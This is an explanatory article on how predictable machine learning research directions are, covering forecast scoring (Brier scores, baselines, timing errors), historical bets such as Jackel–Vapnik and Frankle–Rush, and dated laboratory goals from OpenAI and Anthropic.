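# How predictable the timing and payoff of machine learning research directions are

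## What it means to forecast a research direction

Anyone who pays for, plans or carries out machine learning research has to guess which lines of work will succeed. A funder commits money for several years, and a doctoral student commits a good part of a career, before the results are in. People have made such guesses since the field began. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that people at the Dartmouth conference, the 1950s meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, answered a poll about future progress. Nobody can tell whether such forecasts are any good unless they are precise enough to check against what happens.

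### The machine learning that forecasters talk about

Most current research concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program that consists largely of adjustable numbers, often billions of them. It does arithmetic with those numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". Training adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The result is called a model.

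The oldest recipe needs labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer. Labelling is expensive and slow, so many researchers have looked for ways to do without it. One way is pre-training, a long first round of training on a large, general set of data, often unlabelled, before a shorter round on the task of interest. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Nearly all of the large ones use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, which can draw directly on the other words in a passage when processing each word. A model's compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it.

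Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. A forecast that names a benchmark and a score is easy to check. But it can come true even if little has changed in the world, because developers tune their models to popular benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems. It is a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. Its example is MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. After that, the leading models scored within a few points of one another, so it was hardly useful for comparing them.

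### Directions, payoffs and payoff dates

A research direction is a line of work with a shared method or aim that many people pursue over years, such as training without labelled data. A single paper that tries one trick for doing this does not count as a direction. A payoff is a stated, checkable result of the direction, such as beating the best existing method on a named test. The payoff date is the day somebody first shows that result in public.

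The most important requirements are that a forecast be stated and checkable. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask that its target be well defined and that observers be able to judge it objectively and without ambiguity. "Unsupervised learning will be important" meets neither criterion, since its author can claim success almost whatever happens.

Dates need the same care. A result may circulate as a preprint months before a journal publishes it, and a company may have it internally even earlier. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models forecast scientific results. For each natural-science paper in their collection, they searched several publication databases and preprint servers and took the earliest date they found. This convention is sensible and fits the definition above, but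 a forecaster who correctly predicted when a laboratory would get something working can look slightly early against the public record.

### Four questions in one

"Will this direction work?" usually combines four questions: whether it will work at all, which of the competing methods will work best, when it will work, and how large the gain will be. An invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose a forecaster is considering speech recognition in January 2020. Models are usually trained on recordings that people have transcribed, and the research direction is to pre-train them on recordings without transcripts. The direction pays off if a model pre-trained this way makes fewer errors on a named test of telephone calls than the best model trained only on transcribed speech. Several groups are working on the problem, each with its own method.

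| Question | Her forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work at all? | Yes | Yes |
| Which method gets there first? | Predicting the next stretch of sound | Filling in deleted stretches of sound |
| When? | June 2022 | December 2024 |
| How large is the gain? | Errors fall from 10 words in 100 to 5 | Errors fall from 10 words in 100 to 9 |

She can fairly claim to have predicted that pre-training on raw speech would succeed. But a funder who followed her advice and gave the next-sound group a three-year grant got nothing from the grant, and a company that planned a product around halved error rates is no better off.

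The answers also depend on one another. If she had defined the payoff as halving the errors, even her correct "yes" would still have been unresolved in December 2024. A forecast that "it will work" with no deadline can never be proved false, because the direction could still work later. So a forecast of whether a direction will work must specify the size of the payoff and a date before anyone can score it, but people often leave both out.

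A forecaster who is good at one of these questions may not be good at the others. Wu and colleagues asked six language models separate questions about whether, how and when advances would happen, using published advances from eight scientific fields. GPT-5.4 correctly picked which of four technical approaches would produce an advance 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was right 49.1% of the time about whether a described advance would happen by a given date, about the same as a coin flip. Part of that gap comes from the format, since the multiple-choice options always include an approach that worked. When the same model had to propose an approach itself, an automated grader gave it 3.3 out of 10 for closeness to the method that had succeeded, the highest score of the six models. Wu and colleagues tested only single published results and leave open whether the pattern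 holds for whole fields or long research programmes. They also did not ask separately about the size of the gain.

### This method, or some method

Interpreting the record also depends heavily on distinguishing direction forecasts from capability forecasts. A direction forecast is a prediction that a particular method will succeed, while a capability forecast is a prediction that some method will. For example, the prediction that a computer will beat the world chess champion by a given year is a capability forecast, because it doesn't specify the method.

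For the same target and deadline, a capability forecast is at least as likely to come true as a forecast about a named method, because if the named method succeeds, the capability has been achieved. Suppose three methods each have a 30% chance of reaching a target within five years, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which leaves a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster could therefore expect the capability to arrive on time while expecting each particular method to fail. The capability arrives when the first method succeeds, so a setback to one method may not delay it.

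The field's best-known success is a forecast of a capability, the playing strength of chess programs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 first edition of their textbook, plotted the strength of the best programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly expected a program to overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The line gave no information about how the winning program would work, so it could not have helped a researcher in 1995 choose which approach to chess to work on for the next two years.

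Most forecasts that people have collected and compared are of this kind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the most common target of past forecasts was machine intelligence in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI research will soon speed up enough to make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Neither figure is a forecast of which methods would produce the speed-up.

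A capability forecast sometimes depends on a forecast about a research direction. Sarma and colleagues group experts on artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) partly by what they believe about current methods. Those who think today's designs will suffice with incremental improvements expect it between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think deep learning, the training of large neural networks, will hit fundamental limits and have to be replaced by a new approach expect it in the 2050s or later. The two-decade gap between these forecasts is due in good part to disagreement about one research direction, deep learning.

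Direct tests of method forecasts are newer and mostly smaller in scale. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) examines whether anyone can predict how a research idea will turn out before running the experiments. The motive is that turning ideas into full papers is slow and expensive. But an idea that one team can test is much smaller than a research direction, so success at predicting how ideas turn out is only indirect evidence about predicting directions.

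### Scoring a forecast

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of experts to rate the importance of open questions about AI forecasting. How best to validate the forecasts received the highest mean rating, 4.62 out of 5, though only eight people rated it, so the score is imprecise. The priority makes sense because, without scoring forecasts, it is hard to tell a good forecaster from a confident one.

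For dates, the simplest measure is the signed timing error, which is the predicted date minus the actual date. The forecaster in the invented example predicted June 2022 and the payoff came in December 2024, so her error is minus 30 months, where the minus sign means the forecast was too early. The average of signed errors shows whether forecasts tend to be early or late, but it can hide large errors, because a forecast two years early and another two years late average to zero. Reporting the typical size of the errors, ignoring their signs, avoids this problem.

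The choice of events is a subtler source of bias. All six models that Wu and colleagues tested predicted dates that were too late on average, by between 5 and 36 months. However, every event with a date to predict had already happened by March 2026. The sample therefore excludes any advance that a model expected in 2025 but that has still not arrived, and those predictions would be errors on the early side. Some of the measured lateness may come from this selection. A collection of famous failed promises is biased in the opposite direction.

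Forecasters who are unsure of a date can give a range. Interval coverage is the share of their ranges that contain the true date, and it should be about 80% for a forecaster who gives many ranges with 80% confidence in each. If only five out of ten ranges contain the true date, overconfidence is a likelier explanation than bad luck, which would produce a result that poor about three times in a hundred if the outcomes were independent. Research outcomes are rarely independent, though. A fall in the price of compute can bring forward all ten payoffs and make all ten ranges wrong. Forecasters can also inflate coverage by giving ranges fifty years wide, so width matters too. Ranges for the size of a gain can be judged in the same way.

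Calibration is the counterpart of coverage for events that either happen or do not. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early calibration check of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Their forecasts were informative, since higher probabilities did go with more rain, but the probabilities needed to be lower.

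Brier's more lasting contribution was a score that puts a whole set of probability forecasts into one number. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

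Brier worried about forecasters who shade their answers to suit the scoring system, and squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes the incentive to do so. If a forecaster believes that a direction has probability *b* of paying off and announces *p* instead, her expected score is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when she announces what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for announcing 70%, 0.25 for announcing 50%, and 0.30 for announcing 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when announcing one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory.

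### Why a score needs a baseline

A Brier score is meaningful only when compared with the score a simple rule would get on the same questions. The natural rule is to forecast the base rate, which is how often similar past cases succeeded. If only one direction in twenty reaches its stated payoff within five years, a person who has never read a paper can answer 5% every time and score 0.0475. A forecaster who scores 0.05 on those questions has done slightly worse, even though 0.05 sounds excellent.

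Brier illustrated this with ten forecasts, on occasions when it rained three times. Converted to the modern scale, the forecaster scored 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster removed a little over half of that baseline's error. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a funder choosing among proposals can be well calibrated and still have no idea which one is better.

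Simple baselines can outperform models at forecasting. On Wu and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, always answering "no" would have been right 57.03% of the time, while none of the six models did better than 52.6%. Date forecasts scored 1 for the correct month and less as the error grew, with a miss of a year scoring about 0.30. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.270. Predicting the same date for every event, the average date of all the events after the model's training data ended, scored 0.857.

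That second comparison is too harsh. Nobody could have known the average date in advance, and for GPT-5.4 the events all fell between August 2025 and March 2026, so a single guess near the middle could not miss by much. A fair baseline uses only information available at the time of the forecast. Brier noted that a forecaster would have to estimate the frequency of rain from past weather records. In his example, an estimate of 20% when the true frequency was 30% would have raised the baseline score only from 0.21 to 0.22. Weather services have long daily records, but research directions are far fewer and much less alike, and the base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts as similar.

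## Dated predictions, bets and laboratory goals

Past forecasts about neural networks are one source of cases. Most are too vague to check, but a few name a condition and a date, and some of those are bets. Bets are more useful than ordinary predictions because two people who disagree have to settle the wording beforehand, and the loser has a reason to check that the winner won.

### Two dinners at Bell Labs

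In 1995 the main rival to the neural network was the support vector machine. It classifies a new example by comparing it with training examples and weighing the similarities. It has only one layer of adjustable numbers, while a neural network can have many. Early layers can then pick out simple features such as edges, and later layers can combine these to detect eyes or wheels.

Researchers at Bell Labs, an American industrial laboratory, worked on support vector machines and neural networks side by side. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) dates her part in inventing support vector machines to 1991 and recalls working in Larry Jackel's group there, a stimulating and competitive place. The group included Vladimir Vapnik, whose algorithm support vector machines build on, and Yann LeCun, who trained neural networks to read handwriting.

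On 14 March 1995, Jackel and Vapnik signed a sheet recording two bets, each for a fancy dinner. The sheet appears in the slides for Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues' course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, and Hinton explains its terms in the course lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*.

Jackel bet Vapnik that by 2000 people would understand, in theory, why big neural networks trained by backpropagation work well on large datasets. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how to change each of a network's adjustable numbers to reduce its error. The explanation had to give conditions and bounds, meaning provable limits on how badly such a network can do. Vapnik would also win if he worked out the theory himself. In a second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 nobody would still be using big neural networks of that kind.

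Jackel lost the bet on his prediction because nobody had produced the theory by 2000, and Vapnik lost the bet on his because people were still using the networks in 2005. Neither predicted event had happened when Hinton gave his lecture in 2012, so only a minimum error is known for each date. By then Jackel's date was at least 12 years too early, and Vapnik's is now at least 21 years too early.

Vapnik would probably have won if he had bet only that most researchers would move on from neural networks by 2005. By Hinton's account, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Support vector machines took less expertise to run, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory behind them. But companies went on using neural networks to detect credit card fraud and read cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone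 by surprise* repeats an estimate that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. According to the same history, the networks did badly when researchers tried them on larger and more complex images. A funder who left the field with the majority in 2000 would have had good evidence for doing so, but would have missed the revival of the 2010s.

Hinton says the wait was long because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. Researchers also started training with weights that were too small, so the error signal faded before it reached the early layers. If Hinton is right, someone in 1995 who wanted to predict when the revival would come should have extrapolated the price of compute and the growth of data sets, rather than argue about theory as Jackel and Vapnik did. But he is explaining it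 in hindsight, and he helped develop backpropagation.

The side condition also means that Vapnik could sensibly have taken the bet while agreeing with Jackel's prediction, so a bet does not directly reveal what the bettor believes. Suppose Vapnik thought there was a 60% chance that somebody would find the theory by 2000 and, if somebody did, a one-in-three chance that it would be him. He would win if nobody found it (40%) or if he did (20%), giving him a 60% chance of a free dinner.

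### A gelato for learning without labels

The next bet is much easier to score because it was about a single research direction and a named test, Pascal VOC. This is a benchmark for object detection, the task of finding each object in a photograph and drawing a box around it. The leading detector in 2014 was R-CNN, which scored 54% on the 2010 edition of the benchmark, on a measure that rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms.

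Pascal has too few labelled pictures to train a large network, so R-CNN's developers pre-trained theirs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures labelled by people, and then continued training on Pascal. The usual remedy had been to pre-train on unlabelled pictures. Using ImageNet worked so well that many researchers came to regard its labels as essential.

In September 2014 Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, bet his colleague Jitendra Malik, one of R-CNN's developers, that some method would match or beat R-CNN on Pascal detection by 23 September 2015 without any extra human annotation. If one did, Malik would owe him a gelato. Efros was betting on the general direction of learning without added labels and did not have to name a particular method.

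Efros also worked on the problem himself, with Doersch and a third colleague (Doersch, 2015). They cut pairs of patches out of unlabelled photographs and trained a network to predict where one patch lay relative to the other. They reasoned that a network can't place an ear relative to an eye unless it has learned something about heads. In R-CNN, the trained network did much better than one that started from random weights, and it gave the best result of any method that used only Pascal's own annotations. But it did not match pre-training on ImageNet labels, and Malik won the bet.

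The direction succeeded about four years after the deadline, when He, Fan and colleagues posted *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* in November 2019. Their method, MoCo, makes two altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping it and changing the colours, and trains a network to pick out the matching copy from a large set of other pictures. Pre-training this way beat pre-training on ImageNet labels in seven tasks of detecting or outlining objects, on Pascal and other benchmarks. Efros had allowed 12 months and the result took about 62, so his signed timing error is minus 50 months.

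That figure measures the time until unlabelled pre-training beat labelled pre-training in a like-for-like comparison, but the bet's literal condition set R-CNN's performance as the bar. Detectors improved quickly after 2014, so a better detector could have reached R-CNN's score even with worse pre-training. Somebody may have met that condition well before 2019.

Efros correctly predicted that the direction would work, but he was wrong about when. The method that eventually prevailed was not the patch-position task his group had backed.

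### A review article and a blog

LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton ended their 2015 *Nature* review, *Deep learning*, with some of the field's best-known forecasts. They expected unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, to become far more important "in the longer term". They expected much of the future progress in computer vision to come from systems that use reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, to decide where in a picture to look. They also expected deep learning to have a large impact on language understanding "over the next few years". They had in mind recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, and thought these would improve by learning to attend selectively to parts of the text.

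The first of these forecasts looks very good, since today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. But the forecast included no date or test, so nobody can score it.

The language forecast is more informative because its claims about capability and method can be judged separately. The capability claim was right, since language systems improved enormously within about five years. The method claim was half right. Selective attention became the central operation of the transformer, but the transformer's inventors dropped the recurrent network that the review had predicted attention would improve. A student who followed the review and specialised in attention would have done well, but one who specialised in recurrent networks would have seen the field abandon them within two or three years. The vision forecast did worse. Most of the later gains in image recognition came from larger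 networks that process the whole picture, without a learned policy for choosing which part to look at next.

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, a long list covering self-driving cars, space travel and AI, and promised to review it every January until 2050. He marked items "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or both. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 but by 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and that papers about it existed.

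In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks counted this as having happened in 2023 and named large language models as the next big thing. The year before, he had thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Two of his details hold up well. The key paper on transformers dates from 2017, and the public started talking about language models at about the right time.

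But large language models are deep learning, and they became useful largely because people made them bigger. A reader in 2018 who took "beyond deep learning" to mean a different kind of method would have expected something else, and might score the prediction as still open. Brooks also scored the date generously. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before his window opened, but he counted from the wider public enthusiasm of the following year. Counting from the release, he missed by a month, which is still an excellent forecast for five years ahead. The wording matters more than the month, because whether he predicted deep learning's continued success or its replacement depends on it.

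### The wager on transformers

In 2022, the machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results "in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush that it wouldn't. *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, quotes the proposition.

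The case against the transformer starts with the amount of computation it needs. Its attention operation compares every word in a passage with every other word, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Recurrent networks and a related family, state space models, compress the preceding text into a summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But the summary can't hold everything, so these models have trouble retrieving an arbitrary detail from far back.

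In an interview recorded in October 2022, *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Rush explained why he had bet against the transformer. A state space model called S4 had done well on several tasks. While preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, he had also concluded, rather pessimistically, that the innovations had been in data and training and that nothing important had changed in the core design. He wondered whether the next five years would be the same, and he wanted to back the possibility that a small academic laboratory could come up with something radically new.

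Yet in the same conversation Rush said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet," so the side he took was the opposite of his forecast. Anyone training a very large model has to secure the computers and build the software years ahead, which discourages risky changes. Chip designers then build hardware around the method that works, which makes alternatives even harder to try. Rush described the wager as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

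Outside forecasters have mostly agreed with Frankle. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland asked essentially the same question in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. The combined estimate of 13 forecasters was 72% in October 2024. Metaculus showed 90% in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025, though the last figure came from only 19 people. The Manifold market on a nearly identical proposition gave 64% in April 2026. The wide gap between the November Metaculus figure and the April Manifold figure may be partly due to new models that appeared between those two dates, and partly to the small number of people behind each figure.

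It may also reflect a disagreement over what counts as a transformer. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed the alternatives in *The End of Transformers?*. In the public rankings they checked in July 2025, no model in the top ten was known to depart from the standard design. The top twenty included one partial exception, MiniMax-Text-01, a hybrid that uses a form of attention that needs less computation in most layers and full attention in one layer out of eight. But among models small enough for phones and laptops, some of the alternatives beat well-known transformers on several tests. Fichtl and colleagues concluded that the alternatives would not compete at the frontier "for the foreseeable future", but did not attach a date to this forecast.

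Hybrids have since spread. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, written by a developer of the research institute Ai2's hybrid model Olmo Hybrid, lists recent examples from Qwen, Kimi, Nvidia and IBM. A first wave in December 2023 had faded, partly because the models lost their advantage as they got bigger. Olmo Hybrid has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and its first round of training was about twice as efficient as that of a nearly identical transformer. After further training, it was better on knowledge questions but worse on long chains of reasoning. In June 2026, the model's developers wrote in *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (Ai2, 2026) that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks.

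So a hybrid might hold the best results when the bet comes due, and the bettors would have to decide whether a model with some attention layers is "Transformer-like". According to a Manifold user who asked him, Rush takes a generous view of a similar case. He counts a mixture of experts, a network that sends each word through only some of its parts, as a transformer if those parts are transformers. When Potts asked Rush in 2022 about diffusion models, which produce an output by gradually removing noise, he said he would have to talk to Frankle.

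The other obstacle is secrecy, since the companies behind the strongest models seldom publish their designs. Interconnects puts the chance that at least one of the three leading closed models already uses recurrent layers at about even, but calls this a total guess. If one does, the transformer could have lost part of its position without either bettor being able to prove it. A narrower Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), avoids some of this problem because it would more easily count a hybrid as "derived" from a transformer. It asked about December 2025, and in August 2025 forecasters put the chance of a yes at 90%.

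Despite these doubts, the wager has been useful. It led to an invited talk at MLSys in 2023, *Do we need Attention?*, which treated the importance of attention as an open question and reviewed the evidence on the alternatives. If Frankle wins, the wager would also provide a correct forecast that something would stay the same, a kind of evidence that collections of predictions usually lack.

### Goals that laboratories set themselves

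Since 2023 the leading AI companies have set dates for some of their research goals. A goal differs from a forecast. A manager may set a date that she thinks the team has a one-in-four chance of meeting, because an ambitious target makes people work faster or attracts recruits. A missed date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that she misjudged the odds. Whether companies meet these dates still matters, because they announce them publicly and outsiders plan around them.

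In July 2023, OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work a fifth of the compute it had already secured. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the research on keeping more advanced systems under control. OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed but that it was optimistic.

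The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received the promised compute. The four-year deadline, July 2027, has not passed. The episode is weak evidence of how hard the research problem is, because the forecast depended on four years of steady support and the team did not get it. Estimates of when a direction will pay off need to include the chance that its sponsor loses interest, and OpenAI gave no figure for that chance in its announcement.

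In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set the company a goal that by 2027 interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, "can reliably detect most model problems". The essay also contains what reads like his actual forecast. He would bet strongly that the field, on its current course, would find a dependable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but he worried that AI was advancing too fast to leave that much time. Quoting 2027 as his prediction is therefore a misreading, since that target is several years earlier than the date he was confident about.

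The target will be hard to score. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. Judging whether a method finds most of a model's problems also requires knowing how many there are, including those nobody has found. Examiners could instead plant known faults in a model and count how many the investigators detect, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might fail completely at these goals. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct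 the work and choose the research priorities.

Taken at face value, this is the most accurate prediction in the record, with a timing error of zero. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since human interns need help too, but not with one that requires the system to work for days on its own.

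### When the forecaster keeps the score

OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, and then announced the result. The claim may still be true, but OpenAI would have made much the same announcement in a range of circumstances, so the announcement is weak evidence of what actually happened.

A company that announces a goal without a test can improve its chance of claiming success by choosing a definition at the deadline. Suppose three definitions would seem reasonable to the public, and the company has an independent 40% chance of meeting each one. The chance that it fails all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so it has about a 78% chance of being able to announce success. Real definitions overlap, which makes the advantage smaller, but it disappears only if meeting one definition guarantees meeting them all.

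People can score their own predictions too generously without acting in bad faith. Brooks had nothing obvious to gain from counting language models as the thing beyond deep learning, and he explained his reasoning in public. But someone who scores his own prediction relies on his memory of what he meant, and that memory may have shifted towards what happened. When the wording of a bet is loose, opponents such as Rush and Frankle each have a reason to point out what the other would prefer to overlook, while a company that scores itself has no opponent to do this.

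A laboratory also controls part of the outcome. It can move people and computers onto the project when the deadline is close, and it can stop work once the result meets the goal's definition. Outside forecasters can't do this, so laboratories are better placed than anyone else to predict their own near-term results. For the same reason, a good record on their own goals doesn't show that they could predict when a rival's approach will pay off.

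OpenAI's goal for March 2028, a "true automated AI researcher", is described even more loosely than its goal of an intern, so the two are hard to compare at present. Such goals would be easier to judge if laboratories published the test beforehand and let someone else run it. For the 2028 goal, OpenAI could name a set of research problems, the amount of help allowed and an outside judge.

The table lists these forecasts and two older claims. One is about the perceptron, an early learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in July 1958, as Neuron Makers' *Genesis* recounts. The other is from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat's *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992).

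| Forecast or goal | Made | Due | Outcome | Signed timing error (minus = too early) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy: a perceptron that can read and write, in about a year | July 1958 | About July 1959 | Missed; neural networks were reading cheques for banks by the mid-1990s | About −35 years, for reading alone |
| Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat: current feedforward networks are largely inadequate for hard problems of perception, whatever the hardware | 1992 | No date | Much larger feedforward networks led image recognition from 2012 | None possible |
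| Jackel: a theory of why big neural networks work | March 1995 | March 2000 | Missed | At least −12 years by 2012 |
| Vapnik: nobody uses such networks any more | March 1995 | March 2005 | Missed | At least −21 years so far |
| Efros: match R-CNN without extra labels | September 2014 | September 2015 | Missed; MoCo beat label-based pre-training in November 2019 | −50 months |
| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton: large impact on language, through recurrent networks with attention | May 2015 | "Next few years" | Impact came, with attention but without recurrence | None possible |
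| Brooks: an agreed next big thing beyond deep learning | January 2018 | 2023 to 2027 | Language models in 2023, by his own scoring | Within his range |
| Rush: transformers no longer lead on most language benchmarks | 2022 | 1 January 2027 | Open | Not yet known |
| OpenAI: solve the core problems of superalignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024 | Not yet known |
| Amodei: interpretability reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Open | Not yet known |
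| OpenAI: automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements | Zero, on that account |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open | Not yet known |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake, because only Efros's bet yields an error that is both exact and independent of the forecaster's own scoring. The negative errors also don't all have the same cause. Jackel was too optimistic about neural networks, while Vapnik was too pessimistic and expected them to disappear too soon. Both expected the question to be settled quickly.

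### The predictions that survive

The bigger problem with such a table is that it tends to include the predictions people retell, which are often the very wrong or very successful ones. Hinton showed the Bell Labs sheet to his students because, he said, it was interesting to see what people had believed "and how wrong they were". If Jackel and Vapnik had made a dull bet and been roughly right, he probably would not have shown it. People retell the claims about the perceptron for the same reason. Very successful predictions are also retold, often by the people who made them.

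An invented example shows how much selective memory can distort the record of forecasts. Suppose researchers make 200 dated forecasts, of which 20 are spectacularly wrong, 20 are spectacularly right, and 160 miss by a year or two. Later writers remember half of the spectacular ones and one in twenty of the rest, which leaves 10 spectacular failures, 10 spectacular successes and 8 ordinary misses. A historian who counts these 28 will find that 36% were spectacularly wrong, when the true share was 10%, and will overestimate the share of spectacular successes by the same amount. Ordinary misses, which a funder most needs to know about, will make up 29% of the remembered forecasts, compared with 80% of the original 200.

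People who expect a change may announce it or bet on it, but those who expect little to happen usually just work on something else, so they leave fewer written forecasts. Understanding AI's history describes a deep learning boom that surprised nearly everybody, which implies that thousands of researchers were wrong about what to expect from neural networks. Very few of them wrote down what they expected, so the evidence of their error comes mainly from the handful who did, such as Vapnik.

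Whether a prediction counts as a failure also depends on when someone scores it. Olazaran (1993), a history of the disputes over neural networks, describes how researchers almost abandoned them in the second half of the 1960s, when most of the field came to consider the argument settled. The argument reopened almost 20 years later, and researchers revised many of the earlier conclusions. Someone collecting failed predictions in 1970 would have included neural networks. The same person might have called them promising in 1990, a disappointment in 2000, and one of the great successes of computer science in 2015. Early verdicts are unreliable because an idea can take decades to succeed, and 2026 is still early for judging some research directions.

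Fixing the list of forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, and then scoring all of them, avoids these distortions. Brooks did this with his own predictions, publishing them on a single day and committing to review them every year, including the forgettable ones. Forecasting sites keep every question they have resolved. Polls of researchers since 2016 also record every respondent's answer, whether or not it later seems notable.

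## Which ideas paid off, and how long they took

Few researchers wrote down when they expected an idea to succeed, but most published the idea in a dated paper. Anyone can therefore start from a known success and measure the time between the idea's publication and its success.

### Six waits

The start and end of each wait are debatable. In the table below, each wait starts with the first paper that describes the method for neural networks in roughly the form people use today. Backpropagation starts with the 1986 *Nature* paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, start with a 1989 paper by LeCun and colleagues on reading handwritten postcodes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its running summary, in 1997. The other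 starting papers are by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues on mixtures of experts (1991), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio on attention (2014), and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues on diffusion models (2015).

Under the main rule, the wait ends at the result that histories usually treat as the breakthrough, provided it beat the leading rival methods on a public test. In the last two columns, the wait ends at the first well-documented use in a large commercial service.

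| Idea | Stated | Breakthrough | Wait | Large commercial use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 2012, ImageNet contest | 26 years | Mid-1990s, reading cheques | About 9 years |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012, ImageNet contest | 23 years | Mid-1990s, reading cheques | About 6 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2009, handwriting contests | 12 years | 2015, Google voice transcription | 18 years |
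| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017, language modelling and translation | 26 years | 2019, YouTube recommendations | 28 years |
| Attention | 2014 | 2017, translation with the transformer | 3 years | 2016, Google Translate | 2 years |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2021, generating ImageNet-style pictures | 6 years | 2022, public image generators | 7 years |

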